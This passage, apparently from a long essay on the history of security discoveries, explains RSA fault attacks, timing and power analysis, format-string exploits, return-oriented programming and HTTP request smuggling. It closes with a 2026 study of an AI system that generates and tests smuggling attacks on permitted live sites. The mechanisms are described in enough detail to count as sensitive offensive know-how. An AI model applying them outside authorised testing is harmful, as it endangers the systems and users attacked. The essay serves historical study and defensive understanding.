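The correct signature, 161, and the faulty one, 127, leave the same remainder when divided by 17, so their difference, 34, is a multiple of 17. It is not a multiple of 11, because the fault occurred in the half of the calculation done modulo 11. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 187 is therefore 17, which gives the attacker one prime, and dividing 187 by 17 gives the other. In general, if *S* is the correct signature and *Ŝ* is the faulty one, the attacker computes gcd(*S* − *Ŝ*, *N*) = *q*. Euclid's method does this quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

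Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attacker can use the message in place of the correct signature. In the example, cubing the faulty signature, 127, and dividing by 187 leaves a remainder of 172, whereas a correct signature would leave the message, 2. The faulty signature is still correct modulo 17, so 172 − 2 = 170 is a multiple of 17, and the greatest common divisor of 170 and 187 is again 17. The references in Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997), *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*, date Lenstra's memo to 28 September 1996, three days after the press release.

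### The assumption about hardware

Bellcore acknowledged in a fact sheet that nobody had yet tried the attack in a laboratory. Four years later, in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) still called their attacks "currently theoretical" and knew of no published physical experiment.

They could manage without one because the argument requires little of the hardware. One half of the calculation has to be wrong and the other right, and the device has to release the result. Any error confined to one half gives the attacker a prime, no matter which bit flipped, how many flipped or why. Such an error is easy to get. Nearly all the work is in the two halves, so if the device does them one after the other, a brief fault at a random moment will almost always hit just one.

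The researchers' other attacks require more specific faults. In their first, on RSA devices that do not use the shortcut, the attacker needs about 1,000 faulty signatures for a typical key, each with a single flipped bit in a particular register at a random point in the calculation. For Claus Schnorr's identification scheme, the attacker needs about 10,000 faulty runs, with the flips spread evenly across a register. Boneh and colleagues noted that real faults might not be spread this way. An experimenter could have found that these attacks worked much worse on a real chip than in theory.

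They assumed that real devices make usable errors and release the wrong answers. There was good evidence that computers make errors. Intel's Pentium had become notorious in 1994 for a division bug, and engineers already protected satellites and large computers against flipped bits in memory, which Rowhammer later caused from software. It was also reasonable to think that many devices did not check their answers, because the obvious check is to do the calculation twice, which doubles the time and cancels half the benefit of the shortcut.

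It was less certain that an attacker could cause a useful error in a smart card. Science News described an attacker hitting the card with a pulse of radiation or suddenly changing its voltage or clock rate. Boneh and colleagues wrote that most cards had sensors to detect tampering, so causing useful faults would probably cost more than it gained. The card industry had made much the same objection in 1996. In American Banker's *Card Frontiers*, the security consultant William Hugh Murray accepted that an organisation with Bellcore's resources could break a card, but asked whether anyone could do it cheaply enough to make a profit.

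Experimenters later carried out such attacks on smart cards and microcontrollers, as Bertacco (2012) noted in *Torturing OpenSSL*, citing Christian Aumüller and colleagues for RSA with the shortcut. Aumüller's group published its results in 2002, six years after the announcement. The group switched off the cards' hardware protections, confirmed that the attack worked, and found that a straightforward version of a well-known software defence did not stop it. They then used their measurements to design a better defence. *Bug Attacks*, a 2008 paper, points out that such attacks require the attacker to have the device in hand and disturb it at a particular moment, which is feasible with a smart card.

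### What other groups did with a press release

The announcement gave few details, so later work shows how far other researchers got once they knew that such an attack existed. On 18 October 1996, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir announced in *No crypto is safe* that faults could also reveal the keys of DES, then the standard American cipher. They credited the Bellcore group with the starting point and had implemented their own analysis on a PC. On 29 October, Bao (1996) and colleagues in Singapore complained that the Bellcore announcement was too sketchy to assess, but they too published fault attacks. As of 20 November, the Bellcore paper still seemed to be available only as a press release, according to IEEE Cipher (1996).

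These groups developed new attacks within weeks because they had heard that a wrong answer might leak a key, an observation Bellcore credited to Lipton. Cryptographers who knew this needed no equipment to work out the consequences.

### Timing: a key from many small delays

Kocher had announced the timing attack nine months before Bellcore's press release. In *Announce* (1995), a message to a mailing list, he wrote that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system takes to process messages. *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018) notes that the Spectre and Meltdown papers both trace their kind of attack to his 1996 paper.

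A program that raises a message to a secret power usually works through the exponent one bit at a time. For each bit, it squares the running result, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies by the message. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker who has recorded a few hundred messages and the total time for each, and who already knows the first few bits of the exponent, can repeat those steps for every message and get the same intermediate results as the device.

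The attacker then guesses that the next bit is 1, works out how long the extra multiplication would take for each message, and subtracts these times from the totals. If the guess is right, this removes a real part of each total, and the remaining times vary less from message to message. If it is wrong, the device never did that multiplication, and subtracting an unrelated time makes the totals vary more. For example, if a total consists of three steps that each add one unit of variance, subtracting the time of one step leaves two units, but subtracting an unrelated time with the same variance leaves four. The attacker keeps the better guess and reuses the same recordings for the next bit. After a wrong guess, all later predictions are also wrong and stop reducing the variance, so the attacker can notice the mistake and go back.

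Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) reports measurements of a published software library on a 120 MHz Pentium PC. He timed a million multiplications, which averaged 1,168 microseconds with a standard deviation of 12, and 5,000 complete calculations of about 0.42 seconds each. At those speeds, the multiplications would take about 20 minutes and the complete calculations about 35. He divided the 5,000 timings into groups of 250 and tested whether he could use each group to distinguish a correct guess from an incorrect one. He succeeded in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5 per cent.

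His formula had predicted about 84 per cent. It gives the chance that a single guess succeeds as Φ(√(*j*/2*r*)), where *j* is the number of timings, *r* is the number of steps still unknown, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With 250 timings and 126 steps remaining, this is Φ(0.996), or 0.84. The formula uses no measured times, so Kocher could have made the prediction before running anything, provided that measurement errors were small compared with the real variation. His experiment showed that the errors were small enough on his PC, where two rounds of measurement differed by less than a microsecond on average.

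On other targets, noise matters a great deal because the number of timings needed grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough to attack a system whose times vary by 10 milliseconds, but adding random delays that vary by a second would raise the number to about 10 million. He described his attacks on DSS, another signature standard, and on RSA with the Chinese remainder shortcut as theoretical. Oren Lab's *Temporal Side Channels I*, a university course text, dates the first demonstration of the timing attack to 1997 and its first use against SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, to 2003.

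In Yost (2023), *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher*, Kocher recalled that he lacked the computing power to try the published attacks on ciphers. But he had written a lot of low-level code and knew that instructions took different amounts of time. He saw that timing could give him a much stronger statistical signal, enough to find a key from at most thousands of operations instead of billions. He needed no new mathematics, and said that the most useful class he ever took was statistics. He could not remember exactly how he made the connection, but thought it fairly obvious in hindsight.

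### Power: averaging thousands of traces

Kocher's 1996 paper had warned that a device that hides its timing might still reveal when it finishes through a change in power consumption. He had recently started a consulting company, Cryptography Research, and some clients asked him to test smart cards. He lacked the equipment to open the chips, so he bought the cheapest oscilloscope in a local electronics shop. He told Yost that he could see information about the calculation in the power consumption. Stanford Magazine's *The Sheriff of Cyber City* (2011) reports that in 1997 he and his only employee recovered a chip's secret within weeks, using less than $300 of equipment.

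Kocher, Jaffe and Jun described the method in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). The experimenter puts a small resistor in the card's power or ground line and records the voltage across it, which shows how much current the chip is drawing. The recording of one calculation is called a trace. Sampling a one-millisecond calculation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. A device that could take 20 million samples a second and pass the data to a PC cost less than $400.

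A single power trace from a typical smart card clearly shows all 16 rounds of DES, and a closer view shows whether the chip took a particular jump in its program. If the jump depends on a key bit, the experimenter can read that bit directly. Programmers can prevent this by making the chip follow the same steps for every key.

Differential power analysis works even then, because the current also depends slightly on the data. The experimenter records a trace of the current during each of many encryptions, along with the output, then chooses one bit that the chip computes just before the last round. That bit can be calculated from the output and only six bits of the key. For each of the 64 possible values of those six bits, the experimenter calculates what the chosen bit would have been in every encryption, sorts the traces into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, and subtracts the average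 of one group from the average of the other.

If the six-bit guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the two averages are nearly equal throughout. If it is right, one pile contains only traces in which the chip handled a 1 and the other only traces in which it handled a 0, so the difference between the averages shows a spike at the moment the chip handles that bit.

In one of the published measurements, the spike was about 40 microamps high, several times smaller than the ordinary variation between traces at that point. If that variation has a standard deviation of 200 microamps, a single trace shows nothing useful. With 1,000 traces in two equal piles, the random error in the difference between the averages is about 13 microamps, and the spike begins to stand out. With 10,000 traces, the error falls to about 4 microamps, and the spike is clear.

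The last round of DES uses 48 key bits in eight groups of six. The experimenter can find each group separately, which takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses instead of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Trying every value of the remaining eight key bits takes 256 more.

Kocher (1998) announced in June 1998 that the company had tried power analysis on many smart cards and found all of them vulnerable. By the time of the 1999 paper, he and his colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products. A refined version of the method needed fewer than 15 traces for most smart cards.

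Kocher and colleagues said others had missed such attacks because the work is divided among cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers, who may not understand or review one another's designs. Each group can therefore rely on assumptions that another group's work makes false. In the interview, Kocher said that cryptographers assumed a completely sealed box, which felt wrong to him because he knew a little about each field. When he tried to check the assumption, he "immediately saw things" that he thought more specialised people had missed.

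### The four questions

| | Faults | Timing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts were public? | The RSA shortcut, and the fact that computers make errors | Program code and the time taken by each instruction | The design of DES, and the fact that a chip's current depends on its activity |
| Could a perfect reader have deduced the attack? | Yes | Yes, for a known program and processor | The method, but not whether the signal was strong enough |
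| What had to be measured? | Whether an attacker could cause usable errors in a real card | The noise in a particular target | The signal and the noise in a particular device |
| How long from anomaly to recognition? | Up to 14 years from the publication of the shortcut | Up to about 17 years from the publication of RSA | Almost no time once Kocher looked |

The figures in the last row are upper limits. Jean-Jacques Quisquater and Chantal Couvreur published the RSA shortcut in 1982, and a perfect reader could have found the fault attack then, since the argument takes only a few lines. But few devices signed anything of value in 1982, so part of the delay may be only because nobody had a reason to look. By the mid-1990s, banks were issuing smart cards and companies were starting to sell over the web, so a flaw in RSA was worth finding.

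Lipton himself had come close to discovering timing attacks on keys. *Timing Leaks Everything* recounts that in 1993 he and Jeff Naughton used small delays to work out a program's hash function, the rule by which it decided where to store data. Kocher wrote in 1996 that people already knew timing could leak keys, but would probably expect it to reveal only a little about them. A perfect reader could have calculated that an attacker could recover the whole key by combining many timings.

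Power analysis is the hardest of the three to classify. Someone who had read an electronics textbook and the DES standard could have proposed sorting and averaging the traces, and calculated how many traces each ratio of signal to noise would require. They could not have looked up the ratio for a smart card, because it depends on the chip's layout and on everything else the chip is doing at the time. If the spike had been a hundred times smaller, the attack would have needed 10,000 times as many traces and might have been useless against most cards. The measurement was therefore essential, but it required only common equipment. Oscilloscopes good enough for a first look had been on sale for decades, and thousands of engineers had one on their desk.

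Insight was therefore the limiting factor for all three attacks, although only the fault attack could at first be developed without any measurement. For power analysis, the scarce insight was to doubt that the device was a sealed box, seriously enough to check. That insight may have been less scarce than the open literature suggests. Kocher and colleagues mention TEMPEST, a classified American programme to stop equipment from leaking secrets through electromagnetic emissions, and people working on it may have understood parts of power analysis long before 1997.

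A much better reasoner working only from documents could have described the fault attack in the 1980s, with enough confidence to tell designers to check every signature. It could have done nearly the same for the timing attack. For the power attack, it could have specified the full experiment, including how many traces to record at each noise level, but it would have needed someone with a smart card and a few hundred dollars of equipment to find out whether the attack was practical.

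## Format strings and return-oriented programming: software where tests are cheap

Anyone with a computer can test most ideas for attacking software, without the few hundred dollars of equipment that power analysis took. If a lack of experiments were the usual obstacle, people should have found software attacks soon after the necessary facts became public. Two well-known attacks took much longer. A format string attack uses a function meant for printing text to read and write a program's memory. Researchers reported a crash caused by the underlying flaw almost ten years before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack. Return-oriented programming builds an attack from fragments of code that the target program has already loaded. Hovav Shacham described it in 2007, using facts that had been in processor manuals for years.

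### How text can read and write memory

C programs usually print with a function called printf. Its first argument is a format string, which can contain codes that begin with a percent sign. To print "You have 3 messages", a program passes the text "You have %d messages" and the number 3, and printf replaces %d with the number.

To print a name a user has typed, the program should pass printf the format string %s, which stands for a piece of text, followed by the name. Some programmers pass the name itself as the format string, which works for nearly every name. But if the name contains %d, printf requires a number that the program never supplied. It cannot detect how many arguments it has received, so it reads the next value on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their arguments and working data.

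scut (2001), in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, explained how an attacker can build on this. Some codes print values from the stack. The code %s treats a value as an address and prints whatever text is stored there. The attacker's own input is often on the stack too, so the attacker can include an address in it and add codes until printf reaches that address. This lets the attacker read almost any part of the program's memory.

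The code %n writes the number of characters printed so far to a memory address that the program is supposed to provide. An attacker can raise this number by making printf pad a value with spaces to a chosen width, and so write a chosen number to a chosen place. One useful place is where the program keeps the address of the code it will run next.

### A crash on a noisy telephone line

One stormy night in the late 1980s, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. Rain had made the line noisy, and the noise produced stray characters that kept crashing programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how he and two colleagues followed this up with fuzz, a program that generated random characters. They fed its output to 88 standard programs on several versions of Unix, and between 24 and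 33 per cent of the programs on each version crashed or hung. Fuzzing, which others later used on processors, is named after this program.

One of the programs that crashed was the C shell, in which users type commands. A user can repeat an earlier command by typing an exclamation mark and the command's first few letters. The random input contained an exclamation mark, some letters that matched no earlier command, and a code for printing a decimal number. The shell put this text into an error message and passed the message to printf as the format string. Because the shell had not supplied a decimal number to print, one version of it crashed.

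Miller and colleagues called this perhaps one of their most interesting errors, found its cause, and recommended a simpler printing function that ignores format codes. They also wrote a second input by hand that specified a number 888,888,888 characters wide, and most versions of the shell began printing spaces without end. They had discovered that a user could control how many characters printf produced, which is half of what an attacker needs to write to memory with %n. The 1989 C standard defined %n, though some of the systems they tested may not have supported it yet.

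Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) credits the study with discovering format string flaws. The study did find such a bug in a shell, but the 1989 paper treats it only as a reliability problem, even though the researchers had security in mind. They warned about buffer overflows, in which a program copies too much data into a fixed space and overwrites what comes after it, because the Internet worm of 1988 had spread partly through one. They also listed random testing for security holes as future work, at the suggestion of an anonymous referee. They may have overlooked the shell bug's security implications because a shell runs with its user's own permissions, so people who crashed their own shells gained nothing.

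The study also had little effect on programmers. *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a later account by the Wisconsin researchers, says that the study's results "did not have the impact that we had hoped". Unix programmers were used to such crashes. In an email that McVoy (2022) quotes, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs recalled that Dennis Ritchie, who created C, once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main system directory. Many of the programs crashed, but "nobody was moved to fix the offenders". When Miller and colleagues surveyed their own department, all but one respondent had found bugs they never reported, and about two thirds of those bugs were serious.

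More fuzzing did not speed the discovery. In 1995 *Fuzz Revisited*, by Miller, Koski and colleagues, reported that they had also tested network services and could not crash any of them. But according to scut, a widely used file server called WU-FTPD had contained a format string flaw for more than six years when people found it in 2000, and the remote login service on one version of Unix had contained one for more than eight. Random characters are unlikely to trigger such a flaw in a server, because they would first have to form a command that the server accepts and then copies into a message.

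### From ProFTPD to WU-FTPD

By the summer of 1999, people were checking another file server, ProFTPD, for buffer overflows. On 30 August, Bellamy (1999), in *[patch] ProFTPd remote root exploit*, fixed one by replacing the function sprintf with snprintf, which limits how much text it writes. On 17 September, Twillman (1999), in *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch*, corrected a flaw in a line that already used snprintf.

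ProFTPD displayed each user's current command in the system's list of running programs. Exploit-DB explains that ProFTPD did this by passing the command to snprintf as the format string. A reviewer looking for overflows would have seen that snprintf limits the length of its output and found nothing wrong. Twillman, who remarked that it was "Amazing how much these little things matter," patched the code by just adding the missing "%s".

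Three days later he published a working attack in *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*. The attack overwrote ProFTPD's record of the current user's identity, which gave anyone with an account on the machine full control of it. He warned that the attack could be adapted to other systems, but did not mention that other programs might contain the same mistake.

*Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition* dates public awareness of the danger to nine months later, on 23 June 2000, when someone posted an attack on WU-FTPD. The attack gave a stranger full control of a server that allowed anonymous logins, as many did by default. Within about a year, according to *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities*, experts had found such flaws in dozens of widely used systems.

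Some attackers had understood Twillman's message much sooner. Packet Storm's *proftp ppc* (1999), which attacks the same ProFTPD flaw, is dated October 1999 and marked "PRIVATE Do not distribute". scut credits someone called tf8 with the first format string attack and says the flaws had been public since June 1999, which is hard to reconcile with Twillman's messages. Attackers have good reason to keep a new method secret, so the public record may date the discovery too late.

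Once people knew about the class, its instances were easy to find. scut wrote that a program could search source code for them automatically, and that a thorough one could show that the code contained none, which nobody could do for buffer overflows. He also described a more general cause, which he called a channelling problem: a system sends data and commands through the same channel and relies on special characters to tell them apart. His first example was the telephone network, where callers could take control of a line by playing the network's own control tones. Anyone who had applied that idea to C in 1990 would have had good reason to look at printf. Classifying attacks by this cause would also put SQL injection and format strings in a single class, but fixing one would leave a defender exposed to the other, so it seems better to keep them separate.

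### Attacks without new code

When a program calls a function, it stores a return address on the stack to mark where to continue afterwards. In a traditional overflow attack, the attacker sends machine code as input and replaces the return address with the location of that code. A defence called W⊕X prevents this by ensuring that no part of memory is both writable and executable. The attacker can still send code, but the processor won't run it.

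Return-oriented programming gets around this defence. In the terms used here it is a technique, not a class, because an attacker first needs a flaw such as an overflow, and a defender who fixed every such flaw would be safe from it. But it works on many unrelated products, and it disproved a common assumption, which *Return-Oriented Programming* (Buchanan, Roemer and Savage, 2008) describes as the idea that a system can prevent malicious behaviour by keeping malicious code out.

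An early version of the defence was a Linux patch by a programmer known as Solar Designer, which stopped the processor from running code on the stack. In *Non-executable stack patch*, Solar Designer (June 1997) wrote that the best way to defeat his own patch was probably "return-into-libc". The attacker replaces the return address with the address of a function, such as one that runs a command, in libc, the C library that nearly every Unix program loads. He published working examples that August in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, together with an improved patch. Others had discussed the method on a Linux mailing list months earlier, but nobody had published an attack before his.

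In the same message, Solar Designer underestimated his own idea. He wrote that an attacker could not call several functions in a row, but further down he explained how to call two if the first takes exactly one argument. In early 1998 Rafal Wojtczuk wrote in *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch* that at least two general methods could bypass the patch "fairly easily". McDonald (1999) adapted the method to another processor and operating system in *Defeating Solaris/SPARC Non-Executable Stack Protection*. By 2001 an author known as Nergal had shown how to call a whole series of functions.

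The old method then stopped working on new 64-bit processors. On 64-bit Linux, functions receive most of their arguments in registers, small stores inside the processor, but an overflow lets the attacker control only the stack. In *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, Krahmer (2005) wrote that since neither of the usual attacks worked, "we need to develop another technique". He looked for short pieces of existing code that moved values from the stack into registers and ended with a return instruction. That instruction makes the processor continue at the next address on the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can chain the pieces together. His chains still ended by calling a library function.

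### Shacham's claim and his search

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that an attacker could perform any computation without calling library functions, using only fragments two or three instructions long. Developers had thought W⊕X worthwhile despite return-into-libc because they believed that an attacker could only call functions in a fixed order, with no loops or decisions, and that the library's maintainers could remove the dangerous ones.

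In his method, the stack holds a list of fragment addresses, and the stack pointer, which marks the current place on the stack, moves through the list as each fragment finishes. A fragment that moves the pointer back makes a loop. Decisions are harder, because an ordinary conditional jump changes the processor's place in the code, not in the list. Suppose the attacker wants to skip 40 bytes of the list if two values differ. Some fragments subtract one value from the other and produce 1 if the values differ and 0 if they are equal. Others turn the 1 into a word of all ones and leave the 0 unchanged. A bitwise AND of this word with 40 gives either 40 or 0, and a last fragment adds the result to the stack pointer.

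Shacham found his fragments by searching one version of the C library. Instructions for x86 processors vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late may find a different but valid series of instructions. He compared this to English text without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address". His program looked for every byte that means "return" and worked backwards, checking whether the bytes before it formed valid instructions. It searched 1,189,501 bytes in 1.6 seconds. In the parts of the library he studied more closely, this byte occurred 5,483 times, including 2,054 times by accident, inside other instructions or the numbers they contained.

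Shacham's broader claim is a conjecture that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough useful fragments for an attacker to compute anything. He did not say how large is sufficient, and his evidence was one library, plus a first look at Microsoft's that "seemed promising". For the library he searched, he showed the result directly by building each basic operation from fragments in it. He had to choose these fragments by hand from the program's output, and some were awkward. For example, he found no convenient fragment for multiplication, though he could have built it from addition and logical operations.

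A perfect reader could have predicted part of this without a search. If the library's bytes were random, about 4,600 of them, or one in 256, would mean "return", and the manuals show that a large share of possible byte sequences are valid instructions. But this estimate cannot show whether the fragments include a way to branch on a condition. Someone had to examine the file to find that out, and the search program made this much faster. Examining the file is closer to reading than to experiment, because it doesn't require running the library or measuring anything.

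The accidental fragments were less important than Shacham's paper suggests. Krahmer used only ordinary instructions that the compiler had put there, and Shacham acknowledged that there might be enough of these for an attack. In a longer paper that shares its title with the 2008 talk, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues reported that the method works on several kinds of processor. The main idea was that return instructions let an attacker treat existing code as a set of parts. *Exploit Programming* points out that even the traditional overflow attack depended on the program's own code, which copied the attacker's data into place and then jumped to it. Readers concentrating on how to write the injected code could easily miss this.

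### Insight or incentive?

A perfect reader could have worked out both attacks from public facts, so by this test insight was the limiting factor in both. The format string attack required only the C standard and the source code of a flawed program, both available by about 1990. Return-oriented programming required a processor manual, a copy of a library and the knowledge that overflows can replace return addresses. An attacker had to measure only details such as where a particular program keeps its data, which takes a few trials on an ordinary computer. Nearly ten years passed between the published format string anomaly and Twillman's attack, while return-oriented programming had no anomaly to notice.

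Another explanation is that few people looked because older attacks still worked. scut counted a few thousand published overflow attacks and only a few dozen format string attacks. Someone who could already break into a server with an overflow had little reason to spend months studying printf. If that was the obstacle, the discoveries are better evidence of how people chose to spend their time than of how hard the ideas were.

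This explains the early years of format strings better than the later ones. In 1990 the known example was a crash that gave the user no new powers, and programmers ignored much worse bugs. But anyone who noticed the flaw in WU-FTPD could take control of thousands of servers, and by 1999 people with a strong interest in security were reading the source code of similar programs. They missed this kind of flaw because they were checking for overflows. Overflows worked as well in June 2000 as they had the year before, but people then found dozens of format string flaws within a year because they now knew what to look for.

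Incentive explains much more of the history of return-oriented programming. In 1990 the technique would have been pointless, because nothing stopped an attacker from injecting code. Each step came after a defence had made the previous method harder to use, and Krahmer says this was why he needed a new one. In early 1998 Solar Designer knew ways around his patch but still recommended it, because those attacks took more time. Few systems had such protection, so most attackers could choose an easier target.

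Microsoft, Intel and AMD brought W⊕X to ordinary PCs in about 2004, which gave attackers a reason to look for a general way around it. Shacham published one three years later. Defenders had had a reason to look all along, because they needed to know whether existing code was enough for an attacker before they spent years working on W⊕X. They accepted that return-into-libc was a limited threat, and would have needed only a modest insight to see that this was wrong. The delay until 2004 was therefore mostly due to a lack of incentive, and the delay from then until 2007 was mostly due to a lack of insight.

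The distinction matters for predicting what a better reasoner could do. People ignore most crashes because investigating each one takes time they would rather spend on something else. A reasoner with time to spare could have investigated the C shell crash in 1990, even though it seemed unimportant, and then searched the source code of network servers for the same mistake. It could also have tested W⊕X on paper before anyone sold a processor that supported it.

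## HTTP request smuggling and an AI system that proposes new attacks

Request smuggling is harder to test than a format string flaw, which anyone can check for on their own computer. The fault lies between two servers, which usually belong to someone else. The servers place the end of one visitor's web request at different points, so part of it becomes the start of the next visitor's request. Four researchers described the attack in 2005, and James Kettle of the software company PortSwigger revived it in 2019. In August 2026 Kettle published a study of an AI system that read web standards, proposed 30,000 ways to cause these mismatches, and tried them on 30,000 websites.

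### How one request runs into the next

Browsers and websites communicate through a protocol called HTTP. On a large site, a request first reaches a front-end server, which may filter out attacks or keep copies of popular pages, and then a back-end server that produces the page. To save time, the front-end often sends many visitors' requests back to back over one connection, so each server must separately determine where each request ends.

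A request begins with headers, which are labelled lines of information, and may continue with a body of data. One header, Content-Length, gives the size of the body in bytes. Another, Transfer-Encoding, lets the sender divide the body into chunks. Each chunk is preceded by its size, and a chunk of size zero marks the end of the body.

In Kettle's simplest example, a request gives its length twice, first as 6 and then as 5, and its body is "12345G". The front-end uses the first number and forwards all six characters. The back-end uses the second, reads five characters and replies, which leaves the G unread on the connection. The next visitor's request begins with the command POST, so the back-end reads "GPOST" and returns an unknown-command error.

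With a longer remainder, the attacker can choose how the next visitor's request begins, and therefore what the site does in that visitor's name. The attacker can also get a forbidden request past a firewall, or make the front-end store the wrong page and serve it to everyone. In response queue poisoning, the front-end loses track of which response belongs to which visitor, and the attacker receives pages meant for other people, often including the codes that keep those people logged in.

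Request smuggling is an attack class because the same cause, two servers disagreeing about where a request ends, affects many unrelated products. Neither server has to be dangerous by itself, since a quirk in how one reads requests does no harm if the other shares it. Under the current standard, Transfer-Encoding takes priority over Content-Length when a message has both headers, and servers should treat the message as suspect. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that servers can still disagree if one is older than the rule, accepts a malformed header, or recognises a disguised header that the other ignores.

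### Fourteen years without a safe test

In *HTTP Request Smuggling* (2005), Linhart, Klein and colleagues found the attack's many forms by sending odd requests to pairs of real products. When a request gave two different lengths, two front-end products used the last one and three web servers used the first. The attack worked on all six pairs, including one in which both products came from the same company.

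Someone who understood the standard perfectly could have predicted some of this, because it implied that a request must not have two lengths, and programmers often handle forbidden input in different ways. But nobody could have learned from any standard that one Microsoft server cut off certain requests after 49,152 bytes and treated the rest as a new request. Linhart and colleagues discovered this by testing and used it to get past a firewall. They had not tested every pair for every quirk, and expected many more pairs to be vulnerable.

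Researchers then largely left the subject alone. Kettle (2019), in *HTTP Desync Attacks*, said he chose it by asking which topic really scared him. In his slides, he quoted earlier warnings that people who tried request smuggling would earn no bounties (payments from companies for reporting flaws) and would not be seen as honest researchers.

The fear was reasonable, because the obvious test can affect other users. The tester sends an ambiguous request, follows it with a normal one, and checks whether the second gets a strange response. On a busy site, a stranger's request may arrive first and get that response instead. A few hours after one such test, Kettle opened the site's homepage and saw it trying to load something from a familiar-looking address. Someone else's request for an image had arrived before his follow-up request, and the site had stored the bad response and was serving it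 to all visitors.

Kettle developed a safer test. It sends a request that looks complete to the front-end but leaves a vulnerable back-end waiting for data that never comes. The delay reveals the disagreement, and the test poses almost no risk to other visitors. He built it into a free tool, HTTP Request Smuggler. During the research, he earned more than $70,000 in bounties. PayPal paid him $18,900 for a flaw that exposed its login page, then another $20,000 when he got past the fix a few weeks later by writing the same header in a different form.

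The underlying idea had been in print since 2005, so the cause was already understood. People were held back by the lack of a test they could run on live sites without harming other users, and by their unwillingness to work on a subject with a bad reputation. Kettle provided such a test and was willing to work on the subject.

Other researchers avoided live sites by testing servers in a laboratory. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) used differential fuzzing, which sends the same generated requests to several servers and looks for differences in how the servers interpret them. *SemFuzz* (2026) instead compared each server's behaviour with the HTTP standard. It found a server that accepted a space between the header name Content-Length and its colon, and an expert confirmed that an attacker could use this for smuggling. Linhart and colleagues had used the same quirk in 2005, so this was a new instance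 of a known technique.

The results of laboratory testing depend on which servers the researcher has. Klein (2020), in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020*, reported several odd behaviours that he could not turn into attacks because none of his other devices interpreted the requests differently in the way an attack needs. He published them hoping that someone with different devices would find one that did.

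### Can a model rediscover an unpublished technique?

In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) chose the subject he knew best so that he could tell whether a proposed attack was new. Before building his system, the HTTP Terminator, he tested whether language models could come up with a technique that he had invented and used but never published.

The technique, which Kettle calls the protocol ruler, detects whether a front-end changes a header before passing it on. Nearly all servers reject headers above a certain length. In his example, the back-end accepted 64,040 letters but not 64,041. When he replaced two of the letters with two unusual bytes, the limit fell to 64,030, which showed that the front-end had replaced the two bytes with something ten bytes longer. Such changes can help an attacker find a place where the servers interpret a request differently.

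Someone who knew that servers have length limits and that front-ends rewrite text could work out the technique without measuring anything, so asking a model for it is close to a pure test of insight. Kettle first asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time how to detect a front-end that transforms its input. None of their answers contained the technique. He then asked specifically about unusual characters in headers, and ruled out the easy method of finding a page that displays the header it receives. This raised the success rate to 5 per cent.

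Kettle had arrived at the ruler by adapting a technique he used to find out whether a server tries to connect to a given address. He would compare the server's response times for a name of the maximum permitted length and a name one character longer. He expected this example to help the models too, but when he added it to the question, their success rate fell to zero. They kept proposing ways to measure time and missed the more general idea of using a known limit to measure something.

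Kettle calls this over-anchoring, meaning that a model keeps its answers too close to the prompt, including its irrelevant details. The example contained both a timing measurement and a length limit, and the models copied the wrong one. He concluded that every additional sentence in a prompt can make the answers less original.

Shortly before publication, Kettle repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and they succeeded 30 per cent of the time when given the same example. The improvement is probably real, but the earlier fall from 5 per cent to zero is weaker evidence of over-anchoring than it seems, because he does not say how many times he asked each question. If he asked 20 times, a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would still have about a 36 per cent chance of failing every time. His observation that the models fixated on timing is better evidence than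 the percentages. He also does not give the newer models' success rate without the example, so it is unclear how much the example helped them.

Some of the insight in this test also came from the question, since the models began to succeed only after Kettle told them which part of the problem mattered and which answer to avoid.

### Ideas from 15,000 fragments

The HTTP Terminator works in four stages, which Kettle copied from his own research method. In ideation it proposes attacks, in evaluation it tests them, and in weaponisation it tries to show that a confirmed flaw can do real harm. In the last stage, which he calls the cascade, it uses each discovery to look for others.

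The first goal was to find new triggers, features of a request that make two servers disagree about where it ends. Kettle asked a model for new requests that would expose bugs in how web servers handle connections and stored data. To steer it away from known attacks, he left out the words "smuggling" and "desync", the latter being his term for such a disagreement. The model first suggested a request with two conflicting lengths, the first example in the 2005 paper. Many of its other suggestions seemed to come from Kettle's publications. Some were obscure enough that someone new to the field might have mistaken them for discoveries.

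To get more original suggestions, he gave the model material that had little to do with known attacks. He split 138 technical standards for the web and email into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model took one fragment at a time and wrote one to five requests inspired by it. Removing duplicates left 30,000 candidate triggers. Because the fragments were short, the model was less likely to get stuck on one idea, and each new fragment changed the subject.

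For example, one fragment described how a browser can send data before it has finished setting up an encrypted connection. The model wrote a request that used an obscure header for this early data without the usual accompanying information. It worked on only one website, which seemed to have an Akamai server in front of a Microsoft one.

### Testing on live sites

Kettle's system tested the candidates day and night from one rented server, on 30,000 websites whose owners permitted security testing, usually through bounty programmes. A trigger that works on a server in a laboratory may be useless in practice because nobody has installed that server behind a front-end that parses requests differently. Kettle therefore treated a trigger as only a lead until it had worked on someone else's live site.

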